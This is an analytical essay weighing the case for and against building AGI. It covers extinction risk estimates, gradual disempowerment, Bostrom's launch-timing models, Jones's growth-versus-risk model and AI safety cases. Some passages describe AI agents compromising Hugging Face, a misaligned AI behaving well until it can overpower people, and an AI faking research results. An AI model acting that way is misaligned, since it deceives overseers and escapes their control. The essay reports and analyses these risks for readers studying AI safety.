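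The example shows that nobody can fully test the last step in advance. But people might still learn from an earlier failure, such as a coup attempt by an impatient general with half the soldiers he needed. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, accepts that a weak AI's failed takeover might teach people something useful. One reader replied that the real disagreement was about whether gradual progress gives people more than one try.

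Events in 2026 partly support both sides. The OpenAI agents that compromised Hugging Face were far from able to take over the world, so people got an early warning, as MacAskill would hope. OpenAI then paused only some of its development, which is closer to what Bensinger would expect.

Some researchers have become much more hopeful. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, used to put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 40–50%. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he lowered his estimate to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research.

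Optimists point out that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and so pick up an understanding of human values that researchers once feared they could never teach. Progress has also come in fairly small steps, which has let developers find and fix mistakes. But MIRI argues that an AI can pass an ethics test without having human values, and that small steps help only while people can survive the mistakes.

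Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and is fairly optimistic, told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger and Redwood's Greenblatt agreed that the hardest part would be overseeing systems smarter than people. Dalrymple made his estimate months before AI models began to settle famous open problems in mathematics, so superhuman systems may be closer than they seemed then.

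Even Yudkowsky and Soares don't oppose superintelligence permanently. MIRI wants nobody to build it until there is a scientific consensus that people can do so without destroying themselves, which it thinks could take generations. There is good evidence that developers don't understand their systems well and can accidentally train them to pursue the wrong goal, which is a serious reason to wait. The claims that a wrong goal would be lethal and that the AI would win a conflict with humans rest mainly on abstract reasoning and analogies with chess and evolution.

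*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that a book with such a title ought to be full of evidence. Erdil and Besiroglu are hardly neutral, since they founded a company to automate work, but the criticism is fair. The scientist Michael Nielsen partly answers it in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), pointing out that if a person can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence. That explains why evidence is scarce, but it doesn't justify near-certainty without it.

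### Estimates of the danger

Published estimates of the risk from AI run from about 1% to more than 99%. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told a *New York Times* columnist he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, once called 10% over 20 years a reasonable number to give governments, but in 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Some prominent researchers, including LeCun, dismiss the danger almost entirely.

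| Who | Estimate | Chance of what |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 99.5% | AI killing one particular columnist |
| MIRI's research leadership | Over 90% | Extinction, without an aggressive policy response soon |
| Leike, 2023 | 10–90% | Extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence |
| Hinton, 2024 | Over 50% | "Existential threat" from AI |
| Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
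| Dalrymple, 2026 | 5–8% | Extinction caused by AI, with no further progress on alignment |
| Greenblatt | 7% | Existential catastrophe from misalignment, if countries cooperate and invest heavily in safety |
| Grace and colleagues' survey, 2023 | 5% or 10% (median) | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power |
| MacAskill | 1–10% | Existential catastrophe from AI |

These figures are hard to compare. Amodei's covers a wide range of disasters. Greenblatt's is for a world where people try much harder than they do now to reduce the risk, and he thinks that effort makes a great difference. All are personal judgements, and none comes from a model that has correctly predicted anything similar.

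Fairly ordinary disagreements can produce most of the range of estimates. Kraus divides the argument into three questions: whether alignment fails, whether misaligned AI succeeds in taking over, and whether anything prevents the disaster beforehand. If someone thinks each has an 80% chance of going badly, given that the earlier ones have, the total is 0.8³, or 51%. With 40% for each, it is 6%, close to Dalrymple's estimate. To reach 99.5%, a person has to be about 99.8% sure of each, and nobody has evidence that strong.

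### Harm from AI that obeys

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future even if developers solve alignment and every AI does what its owner asks. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives ordinary people bargaining power on top of their votes. If AI does the work and fights the wars, companies and governments can manage without most people, and those that keep people on will fall behind competitors that don't. People could also lose influence over culture as AI produces more of what they read and watch. These changes would reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need workers can lobby a government that no longer needs the workers' taxes.

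The best reply is that people can keep a lot of power without producing anything. Pensioners in rich democracies don't work, yet governments are afraid to cut their pensions. Voters could claim a share of AI's profits while their votes still count, and aligned AI could help them anticipate what was coming. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers. Countries that live off oil revenue are a more worrying comparison, since many of their governments need little tax from their citizens and largely ignore them. Norway has avoided this, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. These are all analogies, because no country has ever run without human labour.

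Obedient AI would also make it easier for a few people to seize power. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and coups fail when enough of them refuse. AI soldiers that always obeyed would remove that obstacle. MacAskill is relatively optimistic about alignment, but he counts human coups and concentrated power among the other existential-level dangers. An obvious remedy is to spread powerful AI widely, so that no group has much more of it than the others.

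Nielsen argues that this remedy could be dangerous because science will probably one day discover a "recipe for ruin", meaning simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. He thinks superintelligence would speed up the discovery. An obedient system would then be as dangerous as its user. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, tried to get weapons that could kill nearly everyone, but its members lacked the skill, which an AI might have supplied.

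Nobody knows of such a recipe today, but Nielsen argues from past surprises that one may exist. In the early 2000s, researchers accidentally made the mousepox virus far deadlier. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry but insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Before physicists understood chain reactions, it would have seemed absurd that two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city. Nielsen also thinks that alignment research may make matters worse by making AI a better product and so speeding up its development.

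Developers could try to train AI to refuse dangerous requests, or even to avoid developing technologies that human institutions can't handle. Scientists sometimes recognise such dangers in time. Several biologists publicly gave up work towards "mirror bacteria", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. But refusals have to work in every copy of the AI. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an openly available model much more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Controls on equipment for making viruses don't depend on the AI's refusal, so they may be a better defence.

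Nielsen admits that he hasn't made a detailed argument that recipes for ruin exist. He suspects that physicists and chemists find the idea more plausible than economists do because they have a better feeling for what the physical world might contain. If such recipes do exist, a narrow system that was brilliant at virology could also find one, so getting Amodei's cures from a virtual biologist instead of AGI could carry this risk too.

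Better alignment wouldn't answer the arguments made by Nielsen or by Kulveit and colleagues. Both arguments are against building AGI under present institutions, and they would weaken if governments learned to control dangerous technologies and to protect people whose work they no longer needed. AI that can do most jobs at least as well as people would be enough to cause gradual disempowerment, even without superintelligence.

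### A target nobody has specified

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to AGI on engineering grounds in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). Engineers normally decide what a machine is for and the conditions in which it has to work, then test it in those conditions before putting it into use. Developers intend AGI to do almost anything for almost anyone, so they cannot list all the conditions to test. Gebru and Torres want them to build systems with a defined purpose instead. Unlike Yudkowsky, they see warnings of extinction and promises of utopia as products of the same ideology, which they trace back to eugenics.

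Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a related complaint about research in *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025). They say the term "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement, and that researchers put off hard decisions about what a system should do, and for whom, because they expect generality to settle them. They would prefer the field to pursue more specific and more varied goals.

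This criticism rests more on evidence than on analogy. Researchers define AGI in incompatible ways. Hendrycks and colleagues have made AGI much easier to measure, but a system could score 100% on the ten abilities they measure without anyone knowing where it was safe to use.

Supporters of AGI can reply that people test general technologies one use at a time. Nobody tested the computer for every possible purpose before selling it, and a hospital can check how well an AI reads scans whatever else it can do. This approach works for ordinary faults, but less well for harm from abilities the hospital never asked for. A model that reads scans may also be able to break into patient records, and testing its scan-reading won't reveal whether it would. The mathematical results of 2026 make it harder to argue that AGI is a useless research goal, but they don't solve this testing problem.

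This objection applies most clearly to AGI itself, whenever anyone builds it. It still allows very capable narrow systems. A developer could answer it by specifying AGI precisely enough to test, but a system specified that precisely might no longer be general.

### Whether general intelligence is an advantage

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) argues that nobody knows whether general intelligence is useful on evolutionary timescales, although most people in this debate assume it is enormously useful. Our species is about 300,000 years old. Horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million years, or 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria have lasted around three billion. The animals that survived mass extinctions tended to be small and to eat a wide range of food, and palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that helped. Birds with relatively large brains are less likely to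 die early, but mammals with large brains are more likely to go extinct, because they have fewer young and raise them slowly.

Klotz worries mainly that humans appear to be the only species to have created threats to its own existence, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He thinks this follows from general intelligence itself, because a species that can change its surroundings so thoroughly can't always predict the results. AGI might have the same flaw, even if developers aligned it perfectly.

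Klotz's comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it sets a whole group of species, most of them extinct, against a single species. Mammals as a group have lasted more than 200 million years. Cyanobacteria are a poor example of a quiet life, since they filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life at the time. One generally intelligent species, which hasn't gone extinct, can't establish a pattern.

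Klotz accepts that no animal in past mass extinctions was clever enough to stop an asteroid, but he calls it speculative to suppose that a more advanced intelligence would do better. That became less speculative in 2022, when NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. People also want AGI for reasons other than human survival, such as curing diseases, and Klotz agrees that intelligence can be valuable in other ways.

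Klotz's fossil evidence therefore adds little to Nielsen's point that the same knowledge can cure and kill. Klotz concludes that people who want to build AGI should have to show that its risks are manageable, rather than their opponents having to show that they aren't. He doesn't call for a ban. Even a 5% chance of extinction is reason enough to put the burden of proof on the builders, so his conclusion doesn't depend on the fossils.

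## Weighing the benefit against the danger

A large risk can be worth taking, as when someone with a fatal disease agrees to an operation that might kill them. Deciding whether AGI is such a risk requires measuring its benefits and dangers in the same units. A few researchers have built mathematical models that try to do this, mostly by counting years of life.

Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work persuaded many people to worry about AI, has made the most detailed attempt to weigh the benefit against the danger. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone alive today will die of something and superintelligence might cure ageing. He rejects the popular comparison to Russian roulette. He takes a person-affecting view, which judges a choice only by its effects on people who already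 exist. The impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might ever live, leads to very different answers.

### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that without it, the average person has 40 years left, roughly global life expectancy minus the age of a typical person. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year, and at that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years.

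If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, life expectancy after launching is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years as long as

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97%.

If superintelligence only extended the average remaining life to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The general version is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40 in the main example), and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. If life became twice as good, the 33% limit would rise to 67%.

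The limits are this high partly because they come from comparing building superintelligence with giving it up for good. Someone who faces a 50% risk today could also wait for safety research to reduce it.

### When to launch

Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. The risk of catastrophe starts at *P*₀ and falls to *P*₀e^(−*kt*) after *t* years, where *k* is the speed of safety progress. A *k* of 0.1 means the risk falls by about 10% a year. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it and miss their chance of a very long life. The gain and the loss balance when the risk has fallen to

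*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀).

The paper's appendix gives the same condition, solved for the waiting time:

*t* = (1/*k*) × ln[*P*₀(*m*₀ + *k*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

With *k* at 0.1, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes about nine and a half years to fall that far. Launching at once would give people an average of 700 more years. Waiting nine and a half years raises this to about 900, even though a fifth of them die before the launch. Waiting until the risk is down to 1% would take 39 years and give an average of about 550, less than launching at once.

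The formula gives these waiting times for other starting points:

| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |

Bostrom's table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. A commenter on the web version rebuilt the model and pointed out that the figure should be about 31, which the formula confirms.

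Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is fast, the safety work is soon finished. If it is slow, waiting achieves little while people go on dying, so under the model it is best to launch immediately at a risk of 50%. Long waits make sense only when the risk is very high and research reduces it at a moderate or slow pace. If the risk is above 97% and research can't reduce it at all, it is best never to launch. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky could therefore accept the model and still want a ban.

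The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, because that gives an average of 40 more years of life. But Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population each year. Most people are young and will die decades from now, so far fewer would die during a ten-year delay than the model implies. With the actual death rate, the best level of risk at which to launch would be nearer 6% than 19%, and the wait would be about 20 years. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the true answer is somewhere in between.

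### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions about what people want. Many people care less about benefits the further away they are, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts about 5% as much as a year today. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years lived now, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Discounting therefore reduces the benefit of a successful launch from 35 times an ordinary life to less than twice.

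People may also dislike gambling with their lives. Few would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this with a curve from studies in health economics, under which a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much.

Each row of this table adds an assumption to those above it. The waiting times start from a 50% risk with *k* at 0.1.

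| Assumption added | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 9.5 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.6 years |
| Life is twice as good after launch | 72% | 6.7 years |
| Moderate risk aversion | 61% | 8.5 years |

The best waiting time changes by only a few years, which supports Bostrom's claim that these assumptions don't overturn his basic result. The now-or-never limit changes much more. A discount rate Bostrom calls "medium" cuts it from 97% to less than half that, and people who quote the 97% figure should mention this.

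Making life after the launch better has a limited effect on how long to wait. With the same discount rate and no risk aversion, even an infinitely good life would justify waiting 3.4 years, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. A high discount rate can also favour an early launch if life afterwards would be much better, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

### A burst of safety progress, and safety tests

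So far, safety research has progressed at a constant speed. Bostrom expects it to speed up sharply once AGI exists, because researchers could then study the real system and use it as an assistant. He imagines weeks or months of very fast progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then a long slowdown.

Suppose the risk is 20% on the day AGI first exists, researchers halve it within six months, and after that it falls by only 5% a year. During the fast period, it is best under the formula to wait until the risk is below 2%. When progress slows, that threshold rises to 32%. The risk is 10% by then, so the best time to launch is as soon as the fast period ends. Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, it is even worth speeding up the work before AGI to reach the fast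 period sooner.

This advice depends on someone being able to pause at the right moment. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is for the leading developer to use up its lead, but he also says that current leads are only a few months. The expected burst of safety progress is also a guess. Bensinger doubts that AI assistants would help much with alignment, and if he is right, rushing to AGI would use up time without bringing the extra safety.

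Tests could also help people decide when to launch. In Bostrom's model of testing, a new system's risk is at first equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. The probability that a system fails a test equals its true risk. If researchers ran a single test straight away, a pass would lower the average risk to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. Bostrom finds that deciding after each result is better than fixing a launch date in advance, because safe systems can launch early and dangerous ones can wait.

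This is sensible if dangerous systems fail more often. MIRI worries that a misaligned AI would behave well until it could overpower people. If every system passed, passing would be no evidence either way, and the estimate would stay at 50%. Anyone who used Bostrom's rule without realising this would launch systems they ought to hold back.

### Other routes to a longer life

Bostrom's result also changes if people can live longer without superintelligence. In the basic model, if ordinary medicine reduced the death rate to 1/1,400, a successful launch wouldn't extend anyone's life, so no risk would be worth taking for that purpose. In Bostrom's milder example, if people became confident that a treatment would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most could still expect to be alive.

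A commenter complained that Bostrom calculates what such a breakthrough would change but never estimates how likely it is. This gap matters because a virtual biologist well short of superintelligence might produce the breakthrough. Bostrom told another reader that progress on ageing has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason why any pause should come late.

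The answer also depends on how long a person has left to live. With a 50% risk and *k* at 0.1, someone who expects to live eight more years should want superintelligence launched today, while someone who expects to live another 60 should want to wait 13 years. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose. Bostrom argues that policymakers who give extra weight to the worst off should therefore favour an earlier launch than his main figures imply.

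### Risking extinction to get rich

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long society should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction. In an example from the 2023 working paper that the article is based on, the AI makes everyone 10% richer each year but has a 1% yearly chance of killing them all.

Jones's rule is to keep using the AI as long as

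*v* < *g*/*δ*,

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by what a person spends in a year. For an average American, *v* is about $250,000/$40,000, or roughly 6. It goes up as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. In the example, *g*/*δ* is 10, so people should stop once *v* has risen from 6 to 10.

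How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, *v* reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years, by which time the total risk of extinction is 33%. Jones also tries a standard alternative in which well-being approaches a ceiling. Then *v* reaches 10 when people are 57% richer, so they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. Here Americans are already at six-sevenths of the maximum, so even infinite wealth would be worth a risk of no more than one in seven.

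If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* is only 5, and the best choice changes from using the AI for 40 years of very fast growth to not using it at all. Jones calls both of these risk figures "completely made up".

The one big exception to Jones's cautious results is that people should accept much larger risks if AI also helps them live longer, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra money does. This makes his model and Bostrom's fairly consistent. Higher incomes alone justify little risk for people who are already comfortable, and the case for a large gamble depends almost entirely on AI curing ageing.

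Models like these are also easy to get wrong. Houlden, who extended Jones's model in *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), reported in August 2025 that an error in his code had concealed cases in which pausing AI was best.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, reached almost the opposite conclusion by taking the impersonal view. He estimated that our local supercluster of galaxies has about ten trillion stars, and that each could support ten billion people. Every second of delay in settling them would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would still be worth waiting more than ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years would lose only about 1% of the time available, while extinction would lose all of it.

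The timing formula can be adapted to this view. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war, and suppose that a successful superintelligence would remove that danger. It is then best to launch when the risk from launching has fallen to *m*₀/(*k* + *m*₀). If *m*₀ is 0.1% and *k* is still 0.1, that level is about 1%, and a risk that starts at 50% takes 39 years to reach it. When only existing people were counted, the figures were 19% and nine and a half years. Even the impersonal view therefore favours launching eventually, unless other dangers are negligible. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) makes this kind of comparison and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

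Bostrom has not really changed his mind. He already said in the 2003 paper that someone who cared only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, since those people would need to survive long enough to benefit. In the 2026 paper, he works out that case in detail.

Philosophers disagree about which view is right. *How important is population ethics* (2014) names Jan Narveson and Melinda Roberts as defenders of the person-affecting view, which holds that making people happy improves the world but making extra happy people doesn't. One reason to find this attractive, given in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, is that nobody is worse off if a couple decides not to have a child. Derek Parfit and John Broome argued that such views lead to paradoxes. For example, any major policy changes who meets whom, and so which children are born. If a policy made life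 in 2150 much worse, though still worth living, the people alive then would never have existed without it, so it is hard to say whom it harmed. The impersonal view has disturbing results too, since it could justify letting billions of living people die of curable diseases for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction.

### Objections to the person-affecting model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's choice to consider only existing people. He accepts that Bostrom states this restriction openly, but thinks it gives Bostrom an excuse if anyone blames him for reckless advice. Häggström himself cares about future generations, whom the model leaves out. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

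Answering similar criticism online, Bostrom said he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated morality, and thinks it is useful to study the parts separately. That is reasonable, but readers could easily miss that the paper is studying only one part, because it calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" without adding that this depends on ignoring future people. Surgery also normally requires the patient's agreement, as Häggström's point about consent implies. But consent doesn't settle everything, since a young and healthy majority could vote for a delay that the old and sick wouldn't survive.

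A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested how much the choice of view matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people who consider only themselves would launch after eight months and could expect to live another 1,120 years on average. People willing to give up a tenth of that would wait 11 years. They could still expect about 1,008 more years, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. So Bostrom's case for a quick launch depends on people caring almost nothing about the future of humanity, and very few people would say that they care so little.

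Matthew Barnett, a co-author of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, thinks people care less about future generations than they say. He observes that birth rates are falling almost everywhere, that political debate is nearly all about people now alive, and that emissions keep rising despite decades of concern about climate change. In his view, delaying AGI would harm real people, including the parents of those who call for delay. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point.

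One of Bostrom's critics replied that if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, practically any politician would call it a catastrophe, though no existing person's life would be shorter. This example suggests that most people have at least a modest concern for future generations, which is all the commenter's test requires, even though Barnett is probably right that most people put their families far ahead of strangers in the distant future.

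Barnett's position also depends on his beliefs about AI. He thinks extinction is very unlikely, and that technologies such as planes and anaesthesia became safer mainly because people used them and fixed what went wrong. If that is true of AI, a pause would achieve little, and *k* would be close to zero during it. Even someone who took the impersonal view might then oppose a long delay. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that nobody could fix what went wrong after a failure that killed everyone.

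### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

The most uncomfortable objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One reader pointed out that killing 97% of people today to give the other 3% another 1,400 years would then have the same effect on average life expectancy as a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone. The simplest model therefore treats the two as equally good, though almost everyone would find the first monstrous. The reader argued that the gamble is worse, because the surviving 3% could at least have children and carry on.

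Bostrom answered that the simple model only shows when life expectancy goes up, and that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. He added that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance. He also said that killing 97% of people would leave the survivors with vastly more than the victims, which matters to people who care about equality.

His first point is correct, but it makes the model much less useful as a guide to what anyone should do. The distinction between killing and allowing is weak here, because a company that launches a system it expects to kill everyone is doing more than allowing progress. The reader also showed that the problem remains at lower risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the timing model is when it reaches 32%. This has the same effect on average life expectancy as killing about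 a third of the people alive to extend the lives of the rest. Equality is some reason to prefer a gamble in which everyone shares the same fate, but hardly enough to make a one-in-three chance of extinction look acceptable.

### What life-years leave out

Counting life-years also leaves out much of what existing people want. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that many want their children to grow up and humanity to survive, even if that means some sacrifice for themselves. A person-affecting view could include these wishes, since people alive today hold them. Bostrom's paper discusses concern for relatives, but he thinks it roughly cancels out because some people want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and others want to hurry for their parents'. The wish for humanity to continue has no opposing wish to cancel it. Bostrom accepted that people have this wish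 but thought it belonged in a separate analysis.

Some people don't want to live for centuries. Bostrom suspects this is mostly because they associate old age with illness and loneliness. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to live another thousand years.

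The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived to 1,400, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, and the largest risk worth taking would be about one in 80,000. Several readers worried about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. The model leaves these out, and including them would reduce the risk worth taking, though nobody can calculate by how much.

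### The numbers that decide the answer

Bostrom admits he picked the figure of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", but the exact number matters little. If people became immortal instead, the best wait in the main example would fall only from nine and a half years to about nine. Whether superintelligence would greatly extend life at all matters much more. If it gave people an average of 60 more years instead of 1,400, the best wait would be about 20 years. The death rate of healthy 20-year-olds comes from real statistics, but nobody has evidence that an AI could keep everyone else as healthy.

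The starting risk makes a larger difference, and experts disagree widely about it. Suppose that safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year. Under Bostrom's basic model, someone who estimates the starting risk at 5% should launch immediately, and someone who estimates it at 95% should wait 15 years, even if the two agree completely about ethics.

The speed of safety progress matters just as much, and researchers know even less about it. With a starting risk of 50%, a fall of 1% a year favours launching now, and a fall of 10% a year favours waiting more than nine years. Researchers would need to measure the risk at least twice to find out how fast it is falling, and they have no method for measuring it. Bostrom's advice to hurry also depends on AGI bringing a burst of safety progress, and researchers don't know whether it would.

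How much weight future people deserve can't be measured, but giving them even a small weight can lengthen the wait from months to more than a decade. Bostrom advises readers not to focus on the exact numbers and writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

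## What a credible justification would have to show

Bostrom's model depends on numbers that nobody knows, but someone still has to decide what to do in the meantime. When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision usually goes against whichever side has the burden of proof.

### Who has to prove what

Klotz uses the precautionary principle to argue that AGI's builders bear the burden of proof. In its strongest form, the principle holds that when an action threatens serious or irreversible harm, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off precautions. Building AGI easily fits that description, but so does stopping it. If AGI would cure most diseases, a ban threatens irreversible harm to everyone who dies waiting for a cure. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected to strong versions of the principle because they seem to forbid every option, including doing nothing.

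The two mistakes still differ in whether people can correct them. An unnecessary delay leads to many deaths, but people can end it as soon as they learn better, whereas they can't undo an extinction.

The opposite default is that scientists may study what they like until someone shows that it is dangerous. Wang took roughly this position in 2012, and there is a good case for it. Nobody could have proved in 1945 that computers would be safe, and a rule that demanded such proofs would have stopped many useful inventions. But this default suits research whose failures stay in the laboratory, or do damage that people can see and repair. In 1974, before anyone had been hurt, leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and most of the work resumed after they agreed on containment rules the following year. AI failures can also escape the laboratory,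 as one that affected Hugging Face did in the summer of 2026.

People who want a halt must also justify it, because they are asking governments to forbid something. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, accepts this. It proposes a worldwide halt but concedes that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology. It also admits that its halt would give up useful AI, hurt industry, surrender the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian rule.

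They give less support for their central claim, that developers are not on track to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives. They say they won't fully defend it, and argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. For the 10% figure, they rely on expert opinion, including a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, while the majority put it lower.

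It is reasonable to place the heavier burden of proof on whoever wants to take an irreversible step, and to require more justification from those who want a delay as it gets longer and broader. Delaying one training run by six months needs little justification, but a global ban lasting decades needs a great deal.

### The safety case

Engineers in dangerous industries have a standard way of meeting such a burden, called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a document that sets out the reasons and evidence for thinking a system safe enough to use in a particular setting. Whoever writes a safety case states what counts as safe enough, argues that the system meets that standard, backs each step with evidence, and specifies the conditions in which the argument holds. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

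Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Companies in industries such as energy and transport had traditionally shown that a design was safe by following detailed rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that companies could obey every rule without looking for the dangers specific to their own designs. Safety cases later spread to aviation, defence and self-driving cars.

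Buhl, Sett and colleagues found little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although most practitioners think they do. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review found that the document had missed the key dangers. Engineers call documents like this "paper safety" because the people who write them try to confirm that a system is safe instead of looking for ways in which it isn't.

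*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to advanced AI and sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that an AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe (inability), that safeguards would stop it from causing one (control), that it wouldn't cause one even though it could (trustworthiness), or that a reliable AI adviser has judged it safe (deference).

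Inability is the easiest of these to support, because developers can give an AI simpler versions of a dangerous task and watch it fail. But Clymer and colleagues expect this argument to stop working by the time AI can do half of all cognitive tasks, since it would probably have some dangerous abilities by then. Anyone who builds AGI therefore loses the best argument available. Deference can't replace it, because the developer first has to show that the AI adviser is trustworthy. That leaves control and trustworthiness. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 specific arguments on practicality, strength and applicability to very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

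Safety engineers also criticise how AI researchers use safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that safety cases in aviation and nuclear power rely on stable designs and known ways of failing, which modern AI lacks. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers tend to write the case after the system is built, and to argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful choices at every stage of the design, and test flights only supplement those choices. By this standard, a developer who can't explain how training produced a model's behaviour starts at a serious disadvantage.

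### One safety case, from top to bottom

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been sketching safety cases for systems more advanced than any that existed when the work began, so that researchers can see what evidence is missing before anyone needs it. The most useful example, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), concerns an AI slightly better than people that does AI research inside the company that made it.

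The top claim is that this AI won't cause unacceptable harm, for instance by faking results that lead the company to trust a dangerous method. The AI works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send in a question, let the AI work for perhaps 12 hours, take out something like a research paper, and reset the datacentre.

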